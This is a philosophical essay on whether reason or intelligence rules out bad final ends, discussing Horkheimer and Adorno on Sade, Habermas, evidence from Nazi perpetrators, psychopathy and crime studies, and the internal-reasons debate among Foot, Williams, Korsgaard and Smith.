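Adorno and Horkheimer claim that reason provides no "fundamental" argument against murder. Calculating reason does provide many arguments against particular murders, such as the risk of arrest or revenge, and Juliette considers them carefully. But it gives her no argument against a murder that is safe and useful. Hume had raised the same problem with the sensible knave.

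The argument depends even more on what "reason" means. If reason is the ability to organise beliefs and find means to ends, then almost by definition it can't forbid murder for its own sake. If it is more than that, Horkheimer and Adorno have not shown that an argument against murder is impossible. They criticise Kant's attempt and say briefly that the others are worse, but the failure of past attempts doesn't rule out a successful one.

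Adorno and Horkheimer also offer no evidence about how often clever people are bad. They write that "only exaggeration is true", and that a statistical table of a pogrom's victims would conceal what the pogrom was, which only an exact description of the most hideous torture can show. This has some merit as a way of describing a pogrom, but a writer who deliberately picks the most extreme case can't use it to support the no-tendency claim.

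The chapter is meant to defend enlightenment, which readers often miss. Horkheimer and Adorno say Sade's work is essential to rescuing enlightenment because he did not leave horror at it to its enemies. They also find two ideas of reason in Kant. One is calculation, which treats the world as material to subdue. The other is a self that all human beings share, which contains "the idea of a free coexistence" in which they would organise themselves and settle their conflicts through conscious solidarity. Horkheimer and Adorno call this a utopia and return to it on the chapter's last page. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) stresses that they promise, in the book's preface, a positive idea of enlightenment, free from blind domination.

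Adorno and Horkheimer therefore accept the neutrality claim for calculating reason and leave open whether it holds for reason as such. They describe the second idea of reason, that of free coexistence, but don't argue that anyone is bound by it. Juliette could agree that a world of free coexistence is conceivable and reply that she would enjoy it less than her present life.

### Subjective and objective reason

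Horkheimer gave the distinction clearer names in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), based on his 1944 lectures at Columbia University. He called instrumental reason, which takes the purpose more or less for granted, "subjective reason", and reason that judges purposes themselves "objective reason". Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists believed that the world has a rational order, and that a person lives reasonably by living in harmony with it.

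Horkheimer thinks that subjective reason has gradually replaced objective reason. Philosophers used reason to discredit religion, and then discredited objective reason as one more myth. As a result, he says, the statement that justice is better in itself than injustice now sounds as meaningless as the statement that an egg is better than milk. We can still say that justice is good for trade, but then we recommend it only to people who want trade.

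One of Horkheimer's examples is Charles O'Conor, a New York lawyer who argued before the American Civil War that slavery was just, wise and ordained by nature. Horkheimer comments that O'Conor used the words "nature" and "justice" only as empty forms, and that people can use subjective reason to oppose humane values as readily as to defend them. But O'Conor claimed that slavery fitted the order of the world, which goes beyond reasoning about means to an end. Aristotle, one of Horkheimer's models of objective reason, had defended slavery on the same ground. The example therefore counts against objective reason at least as much as against subjective reason.

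Horkheimer criticised Catholic philosophers who hoped to revive objective reason by going back to Thomas Aquinas. He thought that subjective and objective reason should correct each other, because subjective reason alone gives us no way to question a purpose, and objective reason alone easily turns into a defence of whatever order exists. This is sensible, but he doesn't say how we could establish that a purpose is objectively reasonable, as a reply to Juliette would have to.

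### The Kantian reply and Lacan

Kantians can reply that Juliette's maxims fail the universal law test, which asks whether a person could will that everyone act on her principle. The novel offers some support for this. Juliette joins a Society of the Friends of Crime, whose statutes allow murder only in its seraglios, where the victims are captives. Its members evidently need protection from the treatment they give to others. Juliette and her friend Clairwil also throw another friend, Princess Borghese, into the crater of Vesuvius, and Juliette later poisons Clairwil. She depends on people trusting her, and she couldn't get what she wants if everyone behaved as she does.

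But at least one of Sade's libertines could probably pass the test. Amélie, a Swedish woman, asks her lover to promise that he will kill her one day, because she likes the idea of dying as a libertine's victim. Someone who truly wants this can will a world in which everyone murders for pleasure. Kant would then have to rely on his rule that we must treat every person as an end, which condemns Amélie's lover whatever she has asked for. Horkheimer and Adorno say that this respect for persons has no support. Kantians who want to answer them still have to provide that support, as they also have to in the case of the swindler.

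The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan also compared Kant with Sade, in "Kant with Sade" (1963), without mentioning Horkheimer and Adorno. He wrote it as a preface to Sade's *Philosophy in the Bedroom* (1795), which he claims reveals the truth of Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason*. Lacan constructs a Sadean rule by which anyone may claim the right to enjoy anyone else's body without limit. Like Kant's moral law, the rule is universal and ignores everyone's comfort and happiness, including that of the person who obeys it. Horkheimer and Adorno think Kant's idea of reason is too empty to rule out Sade's conclusions, whereas Lacan finds the likeness in the unconditional command itself, which must be obeyed whatever the consequences. His comparison helps explain fanatics, who may sacrifice themselves as readily as others. It is weaker as an objection to Kant, because a rule can apply to everyone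 and still treat each person merely as a means, which Kant separately forbids.

### Habermas's objection

Jürgen Habermas, Adorno's assistant in the 1950s, made the best-known criticism of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). He says that Adorno and Horkheimer commit a performative contradiction, in which the act of saying something conflicts with what is said, as when a person announces that he doubts his own existence. Henry Pickford, writing in the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory, sets out the objection in three steps.

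1. When Horkheimer and Adorno assert something, they use reason to try to say what is true.
2. They assert that every use of reason aims at power and not at truth.
3. So what they assert conflicts with their asserting it.

Saying that they are only telling a story about how reason went wrong doesn't help Adorno and Horkheimer. Pickford compares this to a man explaining how he became a liar. We have no more reason to believe his explanation than anything else he says.

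As Pickford points out, the objection works only if no statement can aim at both truth and power. A military map can do both, since it must be accurate to help an army conquer. The objection also depends on the word "every" in the second step. Horkheimer and Adorno encourage this reading when they speak of "the identity of power and reason", but it doesn't fit their remarks about a second idea of reason. The essay *Redeeming Reason* rejects it, arguing that domination and reason have become entangled without being the same thing. The objection hardly matters to the claim that calculation gives no fundamental argument against murder. Hume said much the same without contradicting himself, because the claim doesn't require calling all reasoning a form of power.

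Habermas's other complaint, which bears more directly on Sade, is that Horkheimer and Adorno show at most that reason began as a tool of self-preservation. They would still have to show that modern science, law and morality have never become anything more. He thinks constitutional government and universal moral principles contain real reasoning about justice, however badly institutions apply it. A judge who strikes down a profitable but unfair law, for example, doesn't seem to be calculating how to survive. Horkheimer and Adorno would say that such principles last only as long as they suit the powerful. That may be true, but the arguments for a principle can be good even if people stop listening to them.

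Habermas's own solution is communicative reason, the kind people use when they try to reach agreement by giving each other reasons. Anyone who makes a claim in such a discussion invites others to question it, so he has to treat them as able to judge it. This gives some content to the idea of reason as free coexistence, but it is less clear that it would restrain a libertine. Sade's characters argue constantly, sometimes with the people they are about to kill. They might owe their victims an honest hearing while the argument lasts, but Habermas needs a further step to show that they owe them anything afterwards.

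Defenders of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* have mostly replied that Habermas misread what kind of book it is. Axel Honneth, a later member of the Frankfurt School, thinks Horkheimer and Adorno use stories and exaggeration to make readers see a familiar society in a new way. Freyenhagen (2024), in *Why Professor Habermas would fail a class on "Dialectic of Enlightenment"*, suggests that they were trying to unsettle their own complacent belief that modernity is the peak of moral progress. Evans (2020), in *The Dialectic of Enlightenment as parody of anti‐enlightenment thought*, reads the book as a parody.

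These readings remove the contradiction, but if Horkheimer and Adorno are only changing how we see things, their statement about murder needs other support. Honneth admits that his reading leaves open in what sense the book can be true. He says the answer depends on whether members of the society it describes will one day accept the description and change how they live, but a whole society could come to accept a false description.

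Pickford tries to fill this gap with a distinction from Aristotle. Some activities, like dieting to become thin, aim at a result and stop when they reach it. Others, like seeing or living well, are complete at every moment and have no such end point. When a person exercises for her health, her exercise is part of being healthy, and she doesn't plan to stop once she becomes healthy. Pickford thinks that instrumental reasoning in its narrow form deals only with ends of the first kind, and that Horkheimer and Adorno want readers to exercise reason more fully, as a continuing way of living.

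Pickford's proposal describes something that means-ends calculation tends to leave out. But cruelty can also be part of a person's way of life. Juliette has no target number of murders that would satisfy her, and each crime is part of how she likes to live. If reasoning can be about a whole way of life, we still need an argument that it favours a decent life over hers. Pickford makes only a modest claim for his proposal and does not offer such an argument.

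## What perpetrators, psychopaths and population studies show

Adorno and Horkheimer described fascism as the political form of calculating reason, but they had no measurements of the people who ran a fascist state. In 1945 Gustave Gilbert, an American army psychologist, gave an intelligence test to the leading Nazis awaiting trial at Nuremberg. They scored 128 on average, against 100 for the general population. Historians have since counted the degrees of the men who organised the murder of Europe's Jews, and psychologists have compared intelligence with psychopathy and crime, including in one study of 700,000 people.

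### Test scores and doctorates

Gilbert used a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue test, one of the most common intelligence tests of its time. According to The Vintage News (2016), 21 defendants took the test, on which only about 2.2% of people score 128 or more. Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the German central bank, scored 143. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands, scored 141, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, had the lowest score, 106.

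These scores are less exact than they look. The test's norms came from Americans, and it adjusted for age, so an old man got a higher score than a young man who gave the same answers. But correcting for such errors would hardly bring a score of 138 down to average. The defendants' careers matter more. They had run ministries, armies and a central bank, and people who reach such posts tend to be able under any government. Gilbert had no comparison group of similar officials who had committed no crimes.

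The scores don't correspond to guilt either. Streicher was hanged. The tribunal acquitted Schacht, as Everything Everywhere's *The Nuremberg Personality Tests* points out, as well as Franz von Papen (134) and Hans Fritzsche (130). The three acquitted men averaged about 136.

On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior officials met in a villa on Lake Wannsee in Berlin to coordinate the "Final Solution to the Jewish Question". Jasch and Kreutzmüller report in *The Participants* that ten had been to university and eight had doctorates. Eight had studied law, the usual training for senior German civil servants. Another participant, Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, had not finished secondary school. Jasch and Kreutzmüller add that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is today. The proportion with doctorates was still far higher than in the German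 population, but this is less surprising among top officials.

Educated men also led the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units that carried out mass shootings of Jews behind the eastern front. Of the first four commanders in 1941, Franz Walter Stahlecker had a doctorate in law and Otto Rasch had two doctorates. Otto Ohlendorf had studied law and economics, and Arthur Nebe was a career policeman. Ohlendorf later testified that his unit had killed about 90,000 people. The SS liked to appoint young graduates to such posts, which partly explains why so many of the commanders had degrees. Still, their education did not stop them from leading these units, and that is enough to establish the compatibility claim for educated people.

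### Whether Eichmann could think

Adolf Eichmann, who wrote the minutes of the Wannsee meeting, organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Hannah Arendt reported on his 1961 trial in Jerusalem, and in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she argued that he was thoughtless rather than stupid. He talked in clichés, and she concluded that he was unable to think from anyone else's standpoint. In her view, he arranged transports across a continent without ever realising what he was doing. Arendt therefore accepted that an efficient planner could take part in mass murder, but she hoped that thinking in a fuller sense was not morally neutral. In *The Life of the Mind* (1978) she asked whether the habit of thinking things over might itself keep people from doing evil.

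Much of Arendt's evidence was Eichmann's behaviour in court, where he had good reason to look like a harmless clerk. Bettina Stangneth, a German philosopher, used better evidence in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011). She studied the notes he wrote while hiding in Argentina and the transcripts of his 1957 talks with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Eichmann told Sassen's circle that he would have been satisfied only if the Germans had killed all 10.3 million Jews on their list. He also wrote at length about why he rejected any morality that applied to all peoples. Stangneth concludes that he had thought about the murders and believed in them, and that he was putting on an act at his trial in Jerusalem.

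Some of the old comrades he was talking to in 1957 hoped he would say the murders were an invention, so he wasn't simply telling them what they wanted to hear. He may still have been showing off.

Arendt's defenders, including the political philosopher Seyla Benhabib, reply that a man who recites racial doctrine can still be thoughtless in Arendt's sense, since he never considers how things look to his victims. But if thinking means giving weight to other people's points of view, then calling Eichmann unable to think means little more than that he didn't care about them.

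### Scientists and doctors under Hitler

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws the opposite lesson from the same period. He accepts that a vast intelligence could in principle care only about making paperclips, but he thinks it would take some effort to separate intelligence from good goals that completely. He rejects a "practical version" of the orthogonality thesis. Anyone who accepts that version, he says, has to give up the idea that learning makes people morally better. On that view, education and knowledge only help people pursue whatever they already wanted. Aaronson believes that education has also improved people's goals, by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. He therefore accepts the compatibility claim and denies the no-tendency claim.

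His main evidence is that few leading scientists supported Hitler. He says the Nazis who held professorships were "mostly mediocrities" who resented first-rate colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. Dung, who defends the orthogonality thesis, accepts the observation and adds that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria.

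But many of them had no choice. A German law of April 1933 removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. Enrico Fermi, whom Aaronson lists among the scientists on the Allied side, had joined the Italian Fascist Party in 1929. He left Italy in 1938, when new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. Jewish physicists had reason to oppose Hitler however gifted they were. It would be more useful to compare more and less gifted scientists whom the regime left alone.

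The exceptions among those scientists are not so rare. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, campaigned for an "Aryan physics". Oswald Teichmüller, one of the most gifted young mathematicians in Germany, led the student boycott that drove Edmund Landau out of his lecture hall in Göttingen. Heisenberg is harder to classify. He never joined the Nazi Party, but he worked on the German uranium project, and Valiunas's *The Most Dangerous Possible German* presents him as a would-be inventor of a Nazi atomic bomb.

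Historians have studied whole professions. Alan Beyerchen, in *Scientists under Hitler* (1977), found that few physicists took up Aryan physics, but few openly resisted the regime. Most tried to protect their own institutes. Planck stayed on as president of Germany's main research organisation until 1937. Michael Kater, in *Doctors under Hitler* (1989), calculated that about 45% of German doctors joined the Nazi Party, a far larger share than among Germans in general. Doctors were much better educated than most Germans, so this counts against Aaronson's view, but it doesn't settle the matter. The regime offered doctors the jobs of their dismissed Jewish colleagues, and many people join parties to advance their careers.

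Aaronson also calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the more thoughtful people. But the war is a single case, and the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did most of the land fighting against Germany.

### A table with invented numbers

Suppose a country has 100,000 adults, of whom 10,000 are brilliant. All the numbers below are invented.

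| | Bad final ends | Decent final ends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Not brilliant | 4,500 | 85,500 | 90,000 |

In this country, 1% of brilliant people have bad goals, compared with 5% of everyone else, so high ability goes with better goals. A historian could still write a long and accurate book about the 100 brilliant villains.

If only the bottom row changes, so that just 450 of the other 90,000 people (0.5%) have bad ends, brilliant people become twice as likely as the rest to have bad ends. The historian's book would be the same in either case. It proves the compatibility claim, but it doesn't provide the two rates needed to test the no-tendency claim. Aaronson's list of scientists who opposed Hitler has the same weakness, because it covers only brilliant people with decent ends.

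Gilbert's Nuremberg scores measure the intelligence of men accused of terrible things, whereas the no-tendency claim is about how many clever people have bad goals. In the table, only about 2% of the villains are brilliant (100 out of 4,600). But if only brilliant people can rise to high office, a psychologist who tests the villains in high office will find that they are all brilliant.

### Psychopathy and intelligence

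Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, deceitfulness and impulsiveness. It interests philosophers such as Peter Railton because psychopathic people seem to understand others without caring about them. The popular picture of the brilliant psychopath owes much to the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in 1941 described the psychopath as "usually more clever than the average person" (quoted in *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*).

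Later measurements don't support him. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies covering 46,784 people. It found a correlation of −.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. We should therefore expect someone who scores 15 IQ points higher than another person to score, on average, only 0.07 of a standard deviation lower on psychopathy.

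Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, found almost the same correlation, −.075, in 34,253 people, though the two reviews share many of their studies. Michels also looked at narcissism and at Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others without firm moral standards. Both had correlations with intelligence of about .02, too small to distinguish from zero. People who like to manipulate others don't seem to be more intelligent than other people, though doing it skilfully may require intelligence.

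The overall figure for psychopathy combines traits that correlate differently with intelligence. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −.09 for impulsive and antisocial behaviour and .01 for the interpersonal and emotional traits. The second figure is close to zero partly because charm and manipulativeness went with slightly higher intelligence, while callousness and lack of remorse went with slightly lower. Callousness is the trait closest to a bad final end, since it amounts to giving other people's welfare no weight. Its link with lower intelligence is some evidence against the no-tendency claim, but the relationship is very weak, and a correlation doesn't show whether intelligence plays any part in causing callousness.

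Michels also pooled the original scores from seven of the samples, 966 people in all, and found a correlation of −.32, though most of the samples showed correlations of around −.1 on their own. One explanation is that the people within each sample were too much alike. A study confined to serious offenders, for example, can't show how they differ from everyone else. But combining two samples can also create a negative correlation that neither has on its own, if one happens to have higher psychopathy scores and lower test scores than the other. Michels trusts the full review more than the seven pooled samples, which seems right.

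Many of these studies took place in prisons, and the most widely used psychopathy checklist was designed for prisoners. This can distort the results in two directions. The checklist gives points for a criminal record, so a callous person who is clever enough to avoid arrest gets a lower score, which can make psychopathy and intelligence look more negatively related than they are. But if callous people are more likely to go to prison and clever people are less likely to, the clever people in prison will tend to be unusually callous, and a negative relationship in the outside world will look weaker among prisoners.

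### Intelligence and criminal convictions

The largest study of crime and intelligence avoids the problem of prison samples by including almost every man in the age group it studied. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) followed 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Military service was compulsory, so nearly all of them had taken an intelligence test at about 18. Frisell and colleagues matched the scores to court records from 1973 to 2009.

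The test used a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Among the pairs of full brothers in the study, men without a violent conviction averaged 5.2 and men with one averaged 3.9, a gap of 0.72 standard deviations. That is a large difference for this kind of research, and much larger than any in the main psychopathy reviews. Convictions became less common at every step up the scale, even at the top.

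Poverty is an obvious alternative explanation, because poor children may get worse schooling and also grow up around more crime. Frisell and colleagues used probit regression to estimate how the probability of a conviction changes with each point on the test. The coefficient was −0.19 before they adjusted for family income, living with a single mother and the size of the town, and −0.18 after.

Income in a census year is a crude measure of a childhood, though, so Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers. Brothers who grow up together share their parents, their neighbourhood and most of the family's troubles. Within pairs of full brothers, the coefficient weakened to −0.10. Some of that change comes from errors in the test, which matter more when the two scores are close together, but the researchers calculated that errors of a plausible size would only have weakened it to between −0.17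 and −0.14. Something that brothers share therefore explains part of the link, but a good deal of the link remains.

If a man has a 5% chance of a violent conviction, the coefficient of −0.19 implies a chance of about 2% for a man who scores one standard deviation higher. The coefficient from full brothers implies a chance of a little over 3%. Even the smaller difference is a real one, though intelligence may not be the cause. A childhood head injury, for instance, could lower one brother's score and also make him more violent.

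Frisell and colleagues note that less intelligent offenders may be easier to catch. For detection alone to explain the drop from 5% to 2%, the police would have to catch the average man more than twice as often as the cleverer man for the same number of assaults. That seems unlikely for violence, since a victim can often name the attacker. Frisell and colleagues also point out that earlier research found the link in self-reports as well as official records, although clever people might be less willing to admit offences. Detection is a far bigger problem for fraud, which the Swedish study left out, so a fraudster like Madoff would have counted as law-abiding in it.

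Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Maria Ttofi and others, which also found that higher intelligence protects against offending. More intelligent people do seem to commit fewer ordinary crimes, but it doesn't follow that they have better final ends. A violent crime usually brings little money and a serious risk of prison, so a selfish man who can foresee this will avoid it, like Schopenhauer's reformed thief. We can't tell from conviction records whether someone avoids violence because he doesn't want to hurt people or because he has worked out that it isn't worth it.

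### Intelligence and cooperation

Studies of helpful behaviour have the same problem. In 2008 the economist Garett Jones reviewed prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. He found that students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a university entrance test. But universities with high scores also have richer students, who may trust strangers more for reasons other than intelligence.

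Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos published a better-controlled experiment in 2019. They grouped people by their scores on a reasoning test and had each group play repeated games among themselves. The higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate and kept it up much better than the lower-scoring ones. The difference was large when players had to weigh an immediate gain against later losses. More agreeable people also cooperated more, but only for a while.

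Kant's intelligent devils would have done just as well, because cooperating in a repeated game serves a player's own interests. The abler players were better at seeing this and at sticking to a strategy. To learn about final ends, we would need situations in which people must give something up to help others and can get nothing in return. Experiments in which people divide money with a stranger they will never meet come closer to this, but their results on intelligence are mixed.

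### How much harm each offender does

The Swedish finding that able men were convicted less often is compatible with the amplification claim, which concerns the harm each offender does, not the number of offenders. In the invented country in the table, if each brilliant villain stole $10 million and each of the other villains stole $10,000, the 100 brilliant villains would take $1 billion and the other 4,500 would take $45 million. Brilliant people would account for about 96% of the losses, despite being a fifth as likely to be thieves.

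Court registers are a poor measure of this. Frisell and colleagues counted a man as an offender whether he had one violent conviction or ten. They did compare types of crime, and men convicted of robbery or homicide averaged 3.6 on the nine-point scale, slightly below the 3.8 for all violent offenders. This suggests that killing someone doesn't require unusual intelligence, but the study contains no crimes on the scale Schopenhauer had in mind.

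Intelligence may also make bad people more cautious. González Moraga, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, say that researchers have largely neglected whether intelligence changes the link between psychopathy and aggression. Preliminary evidence from people outside prison suggests that those who score high on both psychopathy and intelligence have committed fewer crimes. If this is correct, a clever psychopath may offend less often than a dull one, though he might still do more damage when he does.

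The best evidence for amplification comes from organised crimes. Jasch and Kreutzmüller describe the Nazi authorities as running the murder of the Jews like an ordinary administrative procedure. After the Wannsee Conference, officials met in March and October 1942 to discuss people with both Jewish and non-Jewish ancestors, forced sterilisation and the compulsory divorce of mixed couples. Mobs had killed many people in earlier pogroms without this administrative work, but they could hardly have deported victims from all over Europe for years.

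## Whether a fully rational person can be amoral: the debate from 1972 to 2011

Intelligence tests and court records describe imperfect reasoners, so we can't use them to determine whether a perfect reasoner could be wicked. From the 1970s on, several philosophers tried to settle this by argument. The hardest case for all of them is a hypothetical coherent torturer, who wants other people's suffering for its own sake. He has no false beliefs about his victims and can imagine exactly what they feel. He plans well, his desires don't conflict, and he is content with them on reflection. Someone quite like him may never have existed, but if he has made no mistake, then reason does not rule out even the worst final ends.

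### Foot and the rules of etiquette

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), the British philosopher Philippa Foot rejected Kant's claim that moral demands differ in kind from advice about how to get what you want. At the time, even philosophers who rejected most of Kant's ethics accepted this claim. Foot granted that we take back our advice to catch a certain train if we learn that the traveller isn't going home after all, but don't take back a moral demand when we learn that someone has no wish to meet it.

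But rules of etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them. Someone who gets an invitation written in the third person should answer it in the third person, even if he thinks the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't withdraw the remark on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow. Nobody concludes from this that the member has a reason to obey. So a rule can apply to people regardless of what they want and still give some of them no reason to follow it. Anyone who thinks that moral rules always give reasons has to explain how they differ from club rules, and Foot thought nobody had done so.

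Her other premise is that people act irrationally only when they in some way defeat their own purposes, which an immoral person needn't do. She concluded that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". Foot suspected that strict moral teaching gives most of us the feeling that we simply *have* to do what is right. That feeling can mislead us, just as a person can feel as if he is falling when he isn't.

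Foot knew that people would find this view dangerous. She replied that someone who wants other people's good for its own sake is truly charitable and doesn't need a command to want it. She says the citizens of Leningrad weren't troubled during the siege by the thought that only their shared devotion to the city kept the Germans out. Lewis White Beck wrote in *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1971), a reply to an earlier version of her paper, that such a morality would work in practice if people shared the relevant desires. Foot offers no argument to the torturer, who doesn't share them.

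A Kantian will reject Foot's premise about irrationality, and she gives little argument for it. She later agreed that this was the weak point. In a 1995 essay, quoted in the online discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she says she had assumed that reasons must rest on an agent's desires. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued instead that someone indifferent to justice reasons badly, because human beings need justice to live well together. She compared him to a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt. The torturer can accept that he is a defective human being in this sense and still ask why he should mind.

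### Williams and the husband who doesn't care

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, argued for what Foot had assumed. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979) he claims that a person has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from what he already wants. Williams counts a person's loyalties, projects and emotional habits among his wants, and none of them need be selfish. Deliberation includes weighing desires against each other and imagining what something would really be like, which can create or destroy a desire. It also includes correcting factual mistakes. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has.

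Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, since all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that the family are wrong:

1. If something is a reason for a person to act, he could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. Nothing explains a deliberate action except something that motivates the person. Family tradition doesn't motivate Owen, so it could explain his enlisting only if he came to believe that it was a reason.
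3. His family must mean that he would come to believe this by thinking correctly, and not because a stirring speech had swept him away.
4. But deliberation has to start from something he cares about. If it could lead him from there to the army, he had a reason of Williams's kind all along. If it couldn't, he has nothing to reason from.
5. So nobody has a reason that he couldn't reach from his present motivations.

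In a later paper, *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, Williams applied this to a man who treats his wife badly. When someone tells the man that he has a reason to be nicer to her because she is his wife, he answers that he really doesn't care. Brunero explains in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* that if sound deliberation from what the man does care about couldn't lead him to treat her better, Williams has to say that he has no reason to. We can still call the man selfish and brutal, and say that things would be better if he changed. Williams denies only that the man has overlooked a reason. In the 1979 paper, he calls the suggestion that such a person is irrational "bluff".

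Williams claims less than readers often think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he offers only a necessary condition for having a reason, so wanting something need not be enough to give a person a reason for it. The entry also distinguishes reasons from demands. A bank robber who cares about nothing that honesty would achieve may have no reason to stop, but the rest of us can still demand that he stop, for reasons of our own. Williams also doesn't want people to consult their desires before they act. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, compares our motivations to our eyes, which we need in order to see but which don't appear in what we see. For example, a kind husband thinks about his wife rather than his wish to be kind.

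Brunero's objection starts from blame. He imagines a doctor who knows that a drug will cause an allergic reaction and prescribes it anyway, because she has no desire that withholding it would serve. Nobody would accept her not caring as an excuse. This is a strong case, but Williams can reply that we are condemning her character, which we can do even if she had no reason to withhold the drug.

The South African philosopher John McDowell attacked step 3 more directly in 1995. He argued that a person might come to see a matter rightly through upbringing or something like a conversion, without deliberating his way there. Aristotle thought that people acquire good ends in roughly this way. If McDowell is right, the torturer could be missing something that he could not learn from any argument starting from his present desires. Williams himself saw no fixed boundary between rational thought and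 conversion, which makes it harder for him to insist that only deliberation counts.

Kate Manne defended a position close to Williams's in 2014. According to Brunero, she argues that reasons are what an ideal adviser would mention while reasoning with someone, so if even the best adviser couldn't get through to the husband, he has no reason to change. Brunero is unconvinced by this and by the other recent arguments for Williams's conclusion.

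### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

In 1986 the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out that Williams's condition settles nothing until we know what sound deliberation includes. If reason has principles of its own, as Kant believed, then anyone could reach a reason to stop torturing, wherever he started. Korsgaard therefore accepts the condition, and the paper *Internal Reasons and the Boy* lists her among the internalists about reasons. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she tried to derive a principle that every agent has to accept:

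1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. In order to act, they have to treat it as a reason.
2. They answer by appealing to some idea of who they are, such as a mother, a teacher or a citizen.
3. They need ideas like these only because they are creatures who can't act without reasons. Korsgaard, following Kant, calls this feature of them their humanity.
4. So anyone who treats such a role as a source of reasons must also value her own humanity.
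5. Reasons are not private. If my humanity gives me reasons, so does yours.

Step 4 is open to doubt. Nobody could value anything without oxygen either, but we don't have to treat oxygen as an end in itself. Korsgaard can answer that oxygen doesn't make anything worth doing, whereas choosing sometimes does. A stamp collector, for example, thinks collecting is worthwhile only because it matters to him, and so he seems to treat his own choices as important. But the torturer may think suffering is worth causing no matter who chooses it, or he may want to cause it without thinking it worthwhile at all.

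To support step 5, Korsgaard compares reasons to words. If you speak a language I know, I can't hear your words as mere noise. In the same way, she thinks, when you ask me to stop hurting you and ask how I would like it, I have to recognise that you are giving me a reason. But the torturer can understand every word and agree that the pain gives his victim a reason to want him to stop, while denying that it gives him a reason to stop.

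The philosopher G. A. Cohen, replying to Korsgaard in the same book, described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When his nerve fails, the Mafioso tells himself he has to go through with a killing, just as a conscientious person tells herself she has to keep a promise. Korsgaard conceded that the Mafioso's obligation is in a sense real, but said that he would give up the role if he kept reflecting. In 1999 Allan Gibbard made the problem harder with an "ideally coherent" Caligula, whose one basic aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. Unlike the Mafioso, who belongs to a group and respects some of its members, Caligula arranges everything else around this aim, and Gibbard saw no contradiction in that.

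The best-known later objection to arguments of this type is David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Even if Korsgaard shows that nobody counts as an agent without valuing humanity, the torturer can answer that he is a "shmagent", who does everything an agent does except value humanity, and that he has no wish to be anything else. Korsgaard's defenders reply that he can't opt out of agency this way, since he is already acting as an agent when he asks for a reason to be one. This reply works for features that anyone who asks for reasons must have, but it doesn't show that valuing other people is one of them.

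### Smith's prediction that rational people would agree

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith also ties reasons to what an agent would want after reasoning well. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he argues as follows:

1. To say that I have a reason to do something is to say that I would want myself to do it if I were fully rational.
2. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires coherent and unified.
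3. When people argue about what someone has reason to do, they assume that the answer is the same for anyone in that person's circumstances. It can be the same only if all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about those circumstances.
4. So if there are any reasons of the kind we argue about, fully rational people would converge.

Smith expects the desires of fully rational people to converge on something like ordinary morality. If they do, a torturer who is content with his desires has a reason to stop even if he doesn't want to, and his contentment shows only that he hasn't reasoned far enough.

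The argument is conditional, and Smith admits that it could equally lead us to conclude that no such reasons exist. His evidence for convergence is that moral argument has changed minds, for instance about slavery and the treatment of women. But those arguments were between human beings who already had some sympathy for one another. Hume would have expected such people to agree more as they learned more, even though he didn't think reason required them to.

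Making people's desires more coherent can also make them less alike. Suppose a mostly kind woman has an occasional spiteful wish, and a mostly cruel man feels an occasional twinge of pity. Their desires become more coherent when she drops the spite and he drops the pity. David Sobel objected in 1999 that Smith had given no good reason to expect people who start with different desires to agree.

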